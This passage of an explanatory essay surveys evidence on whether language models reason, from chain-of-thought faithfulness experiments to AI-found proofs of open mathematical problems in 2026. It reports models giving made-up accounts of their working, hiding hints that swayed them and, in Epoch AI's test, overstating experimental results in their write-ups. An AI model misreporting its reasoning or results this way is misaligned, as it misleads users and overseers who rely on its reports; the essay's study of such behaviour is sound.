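In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer, Kambhampati and colleagues (2026) question part of this. A model they trained on solutions with unnecessary calculations produced unnecessary calculations too. When they changed only the quantity a problem asked for, the model still calculated some things that only the original question needed, presumably because the way the program builds a problem leaves hints about the question. So a short solution may come from the style of the training solutions as much as from a plan. But the researchers did not examine the network's internal signals, so the evidence from the probes still stands. It shows that information about what was needed was present before the model wrote anything, but not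 that the model used it.

A team at Arizona State University reached a much more negative conclusion from a similar kind of experiment, that language models are not principled reasoners. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, they trained a model from scratch to transform words, for instance by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A model trained on four-letter words failed on words of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to keep to the usual number of steps. It also failed when the input contained meaningless tokens.

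The difference probably lies in the training data. Nothing in a training set of only four-letter words indicates that the length is accidental, whereas Ye and colleagues' models were trained on problems of many lengths. Neither result carries over directly to commercial models, whose training text is far more varied, but together they show that the same kind of network can learn a general or a narrow procedure, depending on its training examples.

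### Tracing a failure to its source

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used internal signals to find out why a reworded question gets a different answer. They changed the names or rewrote the numbers in 677 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars", and gave both versions to three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Qwen2.5-7B went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8 per cent of the pairs, Llama-3-8B on 33.5 per cent and Mistral-7B on 45.1 per cent. Rewriting the numbers caused more errors than changing the names. These figures count only changes from right to wrong, so they may partly reflect answers that vary with any change of wording.

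Han and colleagues took 60 failures per model and ran each reworded question again, replacing the signals at the tokens that differed with those from the original question, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. The Llama-3 failures seem to pass through a narrow part of the network, as one would expect of a shortcut that reacts to how a number is written. In the other two models, the failures seem to be spread out.

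When the team removed parts of the network instead, they could repair about half of Qwen's failures. But they counted a failure as repaired if removing a part in any one of its 28 layers gave the right answer, so many of the repairs could be due to chance. Knowing the location of a fault also did little to help correct it. The best correction they found fixed 12.2 per cent of Llama-3's failures and 5 to 7 per cent of the others'. These results from three small open models don't show how the strongest models fail, but they do show that models with similar scores on a perturbation test can have quite different faults.

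### Working that the model made up

Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, but this was harmless because the answer was right. Lindsey and colleagues found worse cases in the model's chain of thought. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no calculation. It had apparently guessed, though the tracing method might have missed something. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, however, the trace showed the model computing the square root of 64, as it had written.

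In a variant, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The trace showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and then presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. Suggesting an answer did not have this effect on the square root problem, which the model always got right.

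Researchers can sometimes detect such omissions without access to the network. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, the hints swayed the models, which often left them out of their chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested for the problem without adding hints. It used pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Depending on the model, 3 to 19 per cent of the pairs showed unfaithful written reasoning. The study also found that models corrected their own mistakes in mathematics without saying so, though the leading models of early 2025 did this less than earlier ones.

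### Dots, wrong steps and idle steps

Unfaithful steps might still be necessary for the answer. Experimenters test this by changing the steps and checking whether the score changes.

In 2024 researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, as Quanta Magazine recounts. William Merrill, who took part in the study, said, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." The theorems on written steps help explain this finding. A dot stores no partial result, but it gives the network one more position at which to compute, and later tokens can draw on that work through attention. Dots can therefore help with tasks that split into many independent parts. But they add only parallel work, not dependent steps, so they can't help the model follow a ball under five cups, assuming, as before, that TC⁰ and NC¹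 differ.

Kambhampati's laboratory reported a similar result in 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, replacing all of a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct steps also sometimes wrote invalid ones before reaching a right answer.

Puduppully and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on the invented word problems, where a program can check every step. They trained models of the same design on the same problems but with different written steps.

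| Written steps in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10 per cent shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30 per cent shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

(The table gives the share of right answers. A program that always answered zero would get about 15 per cent, because a zero spreads through multiplication.)

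In the last row, the model wrote steps about the wrong problem every time. It still solved nearly all problems of up to four operations, evidently because it could compute those without the text. The average of 81.7 per cent is so high because most of the problems were short. At 11 operations the model got 30 per cent right, and beyond 15 it did about as well as always answering zero. So it needed relevant written steps only for the longer problems. The 2025 result may have the same explanation if the model could largely do that task without its written steps.

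The model trained on lightly shuffled steps wrote no text that passed the checker, yet it did as well as the model trained on correct steps. Text with a few words out of order can still store partial results, so a model can depend on steps that no strict reader would accept as a derivation.

Even the model trained only on correct steps made mistakes on harder problems. On the longest ones, 31.6 per cent of its right answers came with an invalid derivation. More than half of these derivations had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For instance, a step is invalid if it adds the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, even if both numbers are 21. Some of the right answers must have been lucky, since zero is a good guess, but the rate is still high for a model trained without invalid solutions.

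With reasoning models, researchers have instead measured how much each step contributes to the answer. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, also described in the Quanta essay, tested leading open models on benchmark mathematics questions. Between 30 and 60 per cent of their steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and removing half of them barely lowered the score.

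The remaining 40 to 70 per cent did have an effect, and some of the idle steps may be checks. When a person adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second attempt doesn't change the answer, but it would have mattered if the first had been wrong. A model can also write the same result in several steps, so that removing any one of them has no effect.

### Putting mistakes into the steps

If a model uses its written steps, a mistake in them should lead it to a wrong answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this and found that models relied heavily on the steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others.

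In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. The models ranged from 3 billion weights to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers altered these partial solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each. In one problem, a player joins 9 groups with 4 other people in each, and the altered solution states that 9 × 4 = 15.

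Wrong arithmetic like this lowered accuracy by 50 to 60 per cent in small models, but by much less in larger ones. Changing units partway through, for instance from minutes to seconds, lowered accuracy by more than 5 per cent even in mid-sized models, although the altered step was still correct. Leaving out steps, or adding a remark that the problem's author believes a false equation, lowered accuracy by about 10 per cent in small models. Adding irrelevant facts to the solution lowered it by no more than 6 per cent in any model. With only 100 problems, a drop of a few per cent is a difference of only a few questions.

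The large loss in small models shows that they used the written steps without checking them, since otherwise the false step would not have misled them. The resilience of large models is ambiguous, because a model could get the right answer either by noticing that 9 × 4 is 36 or by ignoring the text and solving the problem internally. The strongest models can do either on primary-school problems. Experiments with corrupted steps are therefore most informative on problems close to the limit of what a model can do.

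### Harder problems and stronger models

Defenders of written steps have two good replies to these results. One is that the experiments mostly use easy problems, which the model could solve without writing out its steps. The table above and the removal experiment on Sonnet 4.5 support this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the hidden middle steps, the model lost much less accuracy on GSM8K if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. GPT-6.2 Astra's large gain from longer working on Google's mathematical questions also supports this reply.

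The other reply is that negative results, especially from small open models, may not carry over to the latest products, and every researcher Quanta interviewed for its July essay accepted this. Outside researchers cannot settle the matter by repeating the experiments on those products, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chain of thought. This also weakens the case in the models' favour, because the rewritten summary that Bubeck cites is even less suitable than the original for showing what the model did.

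Neither reply shows that the chain of thought is faithful. It can be essential for storing partial results and still leave out a hint that decided the answer. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, thinks the chances that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful steps are "not very high".

### Right answers with faulty arguments

For most users, the practical question is how often a strong model reaches a right answer by a wrong argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) counted such cases in physics. The study used 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and left out those that only required recalling a fact. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions.

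Of these, 154 had the right final answer, and 24 of the 154, or about 16 per cent, contained at least one false step. In 22 of the 24, the mistake did not affect the argument for the answer. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not change the requested result. The argument itself failed in only two. One question asked, among other things, whether a mute on the bridge of a violin moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but it argued from a drop in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

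So 2 of 154 right answers, a little over 1 per cent, rested on a faulty argument, compared with 31.6 per cent in the small model. The gap is not surprising, since the checker for the invented problems rejects any wrong step and the small model was working well beyond the lengths it had trained on. The physics figure is also uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions and AI models labelled all of them, and in about a fifth of cases the two sets of labels differed on whether a solution contained a mistake. The lead author settled the disagreements, including those on 16 of the 24 solutions.

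The count also covers only the working that the models presented. A model may have found the answer in some other way and then written a sound derivation, which would be valid but not a faithful account of its reasoning. A valid derivation is enough for checking the physics, but predicting whether the model will get the next question right requires knowing how it found the answer.

### From one case to the next

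One clear case is enough to refute the claim that language models only repeat associations. When researchers replace Texas with California inside the network, the answer changes to Sacramento, so the model has combined two facts, at least in that answer. No number of such cases can establish that it always does so, because each trace covers a single prompt. The model also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin. On a slightly different question it might rely on a shortcut like this, as in the syllogisms mentioned earlier, where knowledge about the world overrides a general circuit.

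Failing to find a procedure proves just as little, because the tools recover only part of the computation and work best on short prompts with one obvious middle step. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens spreads its work over all of them, which makes tracing it by hand impractical.

Finding a procedure inside a model doesn't show how reliable the procedure is. The best evidence of this comes from models trained on invented arithmetic problems, because the researchers controlled everything those models saw. Probes found the plan for the solution inside the network before it produced the solution, even on problems longer than any it had trained on. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained such a model, it solved 98.8 per cent of problems with 15 operations and only 58 per cent of those with 23.

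## Mathematical proofs and research done by AI

The researchers who trained small models on invented arithmetic problems did so partly to keep the answers out of the training data. Open problems in mathematics offer the same safeguard, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found. Luck is a poor explanation too, since a long proof has hundreds of steps that all have to fit together. A correct proof of a famous open problem is therefore strong evidence that the system did more than recall. (Obscure problems are weaker evidence, since somebody may have solved one in a paper that hardly anyone read.)

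But a proof doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have combined techniques from its training text, tried many approaches until one worked, or used an approach that a person suggested. One proof also doesn't show how often the same system fails, or whether it does as well on questions where nobody can check the steps. Three results from 2026 differ in these respects.

### Dots at distance one

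In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how the highest possible number of pairs of dots exactly an inch apart grows with the number of dots, *n*. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that nine dots give eight such pairs in a straight row and twelve in a three-by-three grid.

A large square grid of *n* dots with spacing 1 gives about 2*n* pairs at distance 1, because each dot has four neighbours and each pair involves two dots. Erdős found a better arrangement by shrinking the grid. Before shrinking, a dot has twelve others at distance 5: four along the grid lines, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those twelve dots are at distance 1, and there are about 6*n* pairs. Other distances give even more neighbours but need bigger grids, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than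 any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the total eventually stays below *n*^1.01, *n*^1.001 and so on, for any exponent above 1. The best proven upper limit was *n*^(4/3), from 1984, and according to Computational Complexity (2026) people had written many papers on the problem without much improvement.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million dots, this guarantees only about 1.2 million pairs, fewer than the plain grid has, so the advantage appears only in much larger sets. But the conjecture was about the rate of growth, so any fixed δ above zero refutes it.

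The construction starts from the arithmetic behind Erdős's grid. Each dot in the grid corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, since it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Multiplying these two factors by each other or by themselves gives 5, 3 + 4*i* or 3 − 4*i*, and rotating each result by quarter turns produces the twelve dots. The model replaced this number system with larger ones that have richer symmetries, which create many more such coincidences. To show that suitable systems exist, it used class field towers, which are sequences of number systems each built on the one before, and a theory used to prove that some of these towers never end. Number theorists knew both tools well but had not expected them to matter for distances between dots.

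According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specially for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, so people chose the problem but apparently not the approach. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Quanta Magazine reports that two human experts used Codex, another OpenAI model, to produce the rewritten summary of the chain of thought that OpenAI released. Any specialist can check the proof itself, but this account of how the model found it is second-hand.

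### A proof of 250,000 pages

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, about 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a million. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where this function equals zero all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line.

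In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a new partial result, which two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined. In October, OpenAI published a 199-page proof that the outer eighth of the critical strip on either side contains no zeros. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a thin region at each edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's result limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For primes below 10^24, the full hypothesis would allow an error of about a trillion, and OpenAI's result allows about a billion times as much.

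On 20 November Alpöge, who is also at Harvard, published a proof, which he had found with Claude, of the full hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and millions of lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a formally written proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) quotes the note as also covering the generalized hypothesis, a version for a whole family of similar functions. Alpöge put the length of the proof at more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026).

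Lean makes it possible to trust a proof that nobody can read. A person only has to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians mean by it. For OpenAI's October result, that statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library of mathematics.

The proof is harder to interpret as evidence about reasoning. When Lean rejects a step, the system can write another one, so the finished file has no errors even if most attempts did. Voting filtered out errors in much the same way in the system that finished a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi. The length of the proof therefore doesn't show how reliable Claude was at each step. The proof does show that someone or something had a good plan, because Lean cannot suggest which thousands of intermediate results would together prove the hypothesis. Alpöge described the discovery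 as joint work, so the case doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

### Two textbook algorithms

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. Trying every triple takes about *n*³ steps. The textbook method first sorts the list. For each number, it adds the smallest and largest of the others to that number. If the total is below zero, it replaces the smallest with the next one up, and if the total is above zero, it replaces the largest with the next one down. That takes at most *n* steps for each number, or about *n*² in all. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two towns on a map of *n* towns, and the standard methods take about *n*³ steps.

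After decades of work nobody had lowered either exponent, and theorists came to assume that nobody could. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a piece its author wrote two years earlier on the reasons for this belief. The first was that many people had tried, which the author admitted is not mathematical evidence. Another was that each problem is equivalent to 15 to 20 others, so a faster method for one would speed up all of them.

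In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. With a billion numbers, the new exponent would save less than 2 per cent of the steps in 3SUM, and the algorithm's fixed overheads are enormous, so it has no practical use yet. The paper still refutes the assumption, along with a number of conditional results that theorists had built on it.

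The key step solves a different problem. Given two large groups of people, a few clubs, and a list of pairs with one person from each group, it finds which of the listed pairs share a club. One could check the pairs one at a time, or use fast matrix multiplication, which counts the shared clubs of every possible pair at once, including unlisted pairs. The new algorithm adapts a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the parts of the calculation that serve only unlisted pairs. The saving is large enough because the listed pairs use many of the same remaining parts.

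Theorists had already translated 3SUM and shortest paths into this club problem to argue that it must be hard, since a fast method for it would give fast methods for the other two. Once a fast method for the club problem existed, the same translations gave fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths.

The paper credits Claude, in this case an internal Anthropic model, with discovering the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, derived more consequences and wrote the explanation. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

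Vassilevska Williams then tested how close people had been. In 2023 her student Shyan Akmal had written unpublished notes on the approach, which had not worked with the identities they tried. She gave these notes, Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating some related conjectures to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which were less powerful than the internal model, and told them not to use the internet. In one run each, the models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and after a second prompt they found a fast algorithm for the club problem. When she left out the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts.

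This experiment is small, but it separates finding the idea from carrying it out, which the finished proof alone does not. Both models could carry out the idea once they had it, but neither could find it. The internal model apparently did find it, since the notes were unpublished. The experiment also shows how much a hint in the prompt can matter, which is a reason to want to see the prompts behind other AI proofs.

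### How often the attempts fail

Companies announce proofs when they have them, so a list of successes can't show how reliable a system is. OpenAI's release of 6 October, which included the result on the zeta function, is better evidence because we also know roughly how many problems the model was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 given to the model, a success rate of about 9 per cent. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it was given. An earlier announcement had put the success rate at 45 per cent, presumably on a different set of problems.

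For open problems that had resisted specialists, 6 per cent is remarkably high. But the figure does not distinguish between two kinds of failure. Some models report after a few hours that they have no proof, which is honest and useful, while others present a false proof as correct. The more often a model does the latter, the more its users depend on a checker. The best available evidence on false proofs comes from corrections made after publication. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the 372 proofs and repaired 14 others, together less than 5 per cent. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42 per cent of the results.

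The release contains the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether the model started from the problem alone or from something closer to Akmal's notes.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives a broader count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, which avoids relying on the companies' own choice of examples. It found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Some of these solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance. The count doesn't record how many problems were attempted, so it can't give a failure rate, but it does show that the successes are not confined to neglected problems that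 experts could have solved in an afternoon.

Models from more than one company have produced mathematical proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published Lean-checked proofs a few hours apart, each showing that VP and VNP differ.

AI was suspected of being good mainly at finding counterexamples, but by autumn most of its results were of other kinds. A counterexample can be easier to find than a general proof, because the system can try many candidates and needs only one that works. In August the mathematician Timothy Gowers remarked that the most notable results proved by language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples (quoted in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, 2026). The unit distance result fits that description. By contrast, only 78 of the 372 results in the October release (21 per cent) were counterexamples.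 Among djbinder's 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

### Known techniques, new ideas and search

Even if the models did not recall these proofs, they may have recombined things they did recall. The unit distance proof is the clearest example, since number theorists knew all its main tools. An essay published by the Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to the model assuming that Erdős was wrong and working through known approaches until one gave a counterexample. The essay adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

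In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes recognising a favourite trick from his own work in the October release. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant field, and OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that have almost nothing to do with each other. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", even though he had already used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun.

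Other proofs contain parts that specialists did not recognise. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard method. Dana Moshkovitz has spent much of her career working towards a proof of the conjecture. Her husband published her messages about the new proof in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that it introduces a completely new and bizarre code, unlike either of the codes normally used in the field, and she thought a more natural proof might exist. She was reading the paper on the night of its release, so this was a first impression, but she would have known the code if it were standard.

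So recombination describes some of the proofs better than others. Where it does apply, it is compatible with deduction. Most human mathematics also combines known techniques, and the new part is showing that they fit together. Nobody had written down the derivation that leads from class field towers to distances between dots, so the model could not have copied it. Pattern completion in the narrow sense also doesn't easily explain why the results contradicted the conjectures. Most of what people had written about the unit distance problem and about 3SUM supported the conjectures, so a system that continued in the spirit of its training text should have supported them too. This pull was visible in Vassilevska Williams's experiment. When she asked the two models whether their algorithm refuted the 3SUM assumption, both derived that it did and then expressed doubt because the conclusion was so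 surprising.

Kambhampati holds a more flexible version of the pattern-completion view. He thinks a reasoning model learns what steps look like, strings them together into something plausible, and relies on verification to pick out the good results. If the model makes enough attempts, this view can explain discoveries as the result of search. Mitchell and Izmailov both mentioned a precedent to Quanta Magazine. In the 1990s, a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by examining huge numbers of positions.

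The amount of computing used limits how much this explanation can account for. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October release took about three hours of the computing behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If one attempt at a proof takes 20,000 tokens, even the upper figure allows only a thousand attempts. A system that strung together plausible steps at random would have almost no chance of succeeding in a thousand attempts, because the number of possible sixty-page arguments is enormous. The attempts must have been very good on average, or each must have benefited from the ones before it. The calculation does not cover the zeta function result, which came from outside the standard procedure, and no comparable figure exists for Alpöge's proof.

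A 62-page account that OpenAI released in August suggests that the attempts did build on one another. It explains how OpenAI's model reached ten mathematical results that the company had already published. 新智元's *OpenAI公开62页核心手稿！AI连破十大「菲尔兹奖级」难题* (2026) describes the account. One result concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. According to the account, the model first tried an estimate based on the overall size of a certain function and got stuck. It then worked out that it was stuck because the overall size does not show where the function is negative, and it switched to a transform that preserves this information. In another problem, it needed a single object with a certain property, but the available theorem supplied many. Its first way of choosing among them failed, and it replaced the quantity it had been averaging with a bounded one.

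A mathematician would want a search to go this way, with each failure narrowing the next attempt. However, the account is AI-written, based on the raw chains of thought and the finished papers, and was produced without help from OpenAI's staff. A summary written after the solution is known can easily make a wandering search look purposeful. The document is therefore reasonable evidence of which approaches the model tried, but poor evidence of why it dropped them.

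Wide search with a checker explains the proofs only if the system proposing the steps is already good at proposing valid ones. The unit distance case is the strongest evidence for this, because Bubeck says the model worked without Lean. But OpenAI may have run it more than once before it succeeded.

### Research without a checker

Most research can't be checked as definitively as a mathematical proof. Someone who proposes a better way to train a neural network has to test it with experiments, which cost money and give noisy results, and a method that works in a small trial may fail in a larger one.

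*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its gain, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

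GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, so its low score is not a sign of general weakness. The gap more likely reflects the kind of task. A model working on a proof can check each step against the rules of logic by writing more text, whereas a model working on a training method has to wait for an experiment to end and then judge whether a small improvement is real. Still, Epoch AI's test compares two models with one human method. Most human researchers would also fail to match a particular recent advance on the same budget, and the report doesn't give a typical researcher's score.

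Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar result in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the answers could not be in the training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the study shows more precisely than a score would that the agents' weakness was in producing findings an expert would accept, not in the engineering.

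Those models are a generation behind the best ones of December 2026, and results in mathematics changed completely over a similar period. The overstated write-ups matter more for the question of reasoning. A false claim in mathematics fails when Lean or a specialist checks it, but readers of experimental work often have only the write-up and have to repeat the experiments to find out whether its conclusion follows from them.

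### What a solved problem is worth

On 11 September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

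*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes an earlier remark by the mathematician William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Solving a famous problem is normally good evidence of understanding, because people have to develop new concepts to do it. It stops being good evidence if a system can produce a solution that leaves everybody as puzzled as before.

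People have understood some of these proofs better than others. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, gave "a moderated yes" when considering whether it had taught people anything new about the problem, because he thought it showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than they had suspected. Two experts turned the 3SUM algorithm into an explanation that non-specialists can follow. When the Unique Games proof appeared, Moshkovitz found it impossible to read without help from an AI model, which had to assemble the main claims from all over the paper. Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the 372 results. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis may take far longer to understand.

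Bubeck would rather discuss what models can do than why. He told Quanta Magazine two months before the declaration that he aims to build models that solve important problems and so speed up science. Mitchell sees some sense in this. She points to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, which biologists use although nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on. But she also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them on questions where they can't verify the answer.

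The two sides disagree partly because the medallists care about what people learn from a proof, while Bubeck cares about whether the result is true and useful. Bubeck has the better case on whether a theorem holds, since Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of where it came from. His argument does not carry over to Epoch AI's experiments, where the models' write-ups went beyond what the data supported and would have misled a reader who took the reported results at face value.

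## Changes of design proposed as routes to consistent reasoning

The proof assistant Lean rejects invalid steps, so mathematicians can trust a proof that nobody has read. Researchers have proposed several ways to make AI systems similarly dependable on other problems. Some add a tool to an unchanged language model, such as a checker or a program that runs the model's code. Others change the network itself, for example by running its layers more than once. A high score doesn't show that the new design caused it, so the most useful evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much its performance changes.

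### A checker outside the model

Kambhampati thinks language models are good at guessing and bad at verifying. In 2024 his group proposed LLM-Modulo, which separates the two jobs. A language model generates a plan, and other programs check it for faults. One program might check that each action is possible at that point in the plan, and another that the plan stays within a budget. The software lists any faults in a new prompt, and the model tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

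On simple block-stacking problems, GPT-4 alone found a correct plan about a third of the time. With a plan checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, it reached 82 per cent. On the same problems with disguised names, it reached only about 10 per cent. Repeated guessing would produce this pattern. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

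1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed 92 per cent of the time, but this falls to 5 per cent if the chance per attempt is 0.1 per cent. A checker can therefore make a model much more dependable on problems it sometimes solves, but does little for problems it almost never solves.

Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) then tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning problems with parts of the loop removed. Its results collapsed when it had to criticise its own answers instead of relying on an outside checker. But when the checker only told the model to try again, most of the gain from outside checking remained. So the improvement came mostly from rejecting bad guesses rather than from the model learning from criticism.

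Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses the proof checker Lean both in training and when it is tested. Given a problem stated in Lean, the network proposes a step, Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved, and a search procedure explores the most promising branches. Every completed proof becomes training material. To supply practice problems, another model translated millions of ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because proving or refuting a mistranslated statement is still good practice.

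Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question, so a bad translation can leave that question unanswered. For example, if someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers, but forgets to exclude zero, Lean will accept a refutation, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If the assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

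Such mismatches are common even in published tests. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found that the English and Lean versions disagreed in more than half of a standard set of competition problems. The best models could supposedly translate 97 per cent of problems and prove 69 per cent of formal statements, which would give about 67 per cent for both steps. When the researchers required the final proof to match the English question, the best combination reached about 36 per cent, rising to 70 per cent after they corrected the statements.

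Plan checkers have the same limit. If the problem description omits that a lorry holds only ten boxes, the checker will pass a plan that loads twenty. Many important questions, such as whether a drug trial supports its conclusion, have no complete checker.

### Writing programs and training during the test

A model can also turn part of a question into something a computer can check. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the example grids. He scored 43 per cent, according to Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent when it answered directly. Its weights were the same, so the gain came from the prompts, the search and the testing. Berman then took first place with Claude Sonnet 3.5 by ranking the programs on how well they reproduced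 the examples, giving the best ones back to the model to revise, and repeating this for several generations.

Testing a program on examples is a much weaker check than verifying a proof in Lean. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's programs implement the right rule, and another 2 per cent implement wrong rules that fit every example. Then two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong, and writing more programs doesn't change that proportion. A vote among the passing programs helps only if the wrong ones give different outputs for the test grid.

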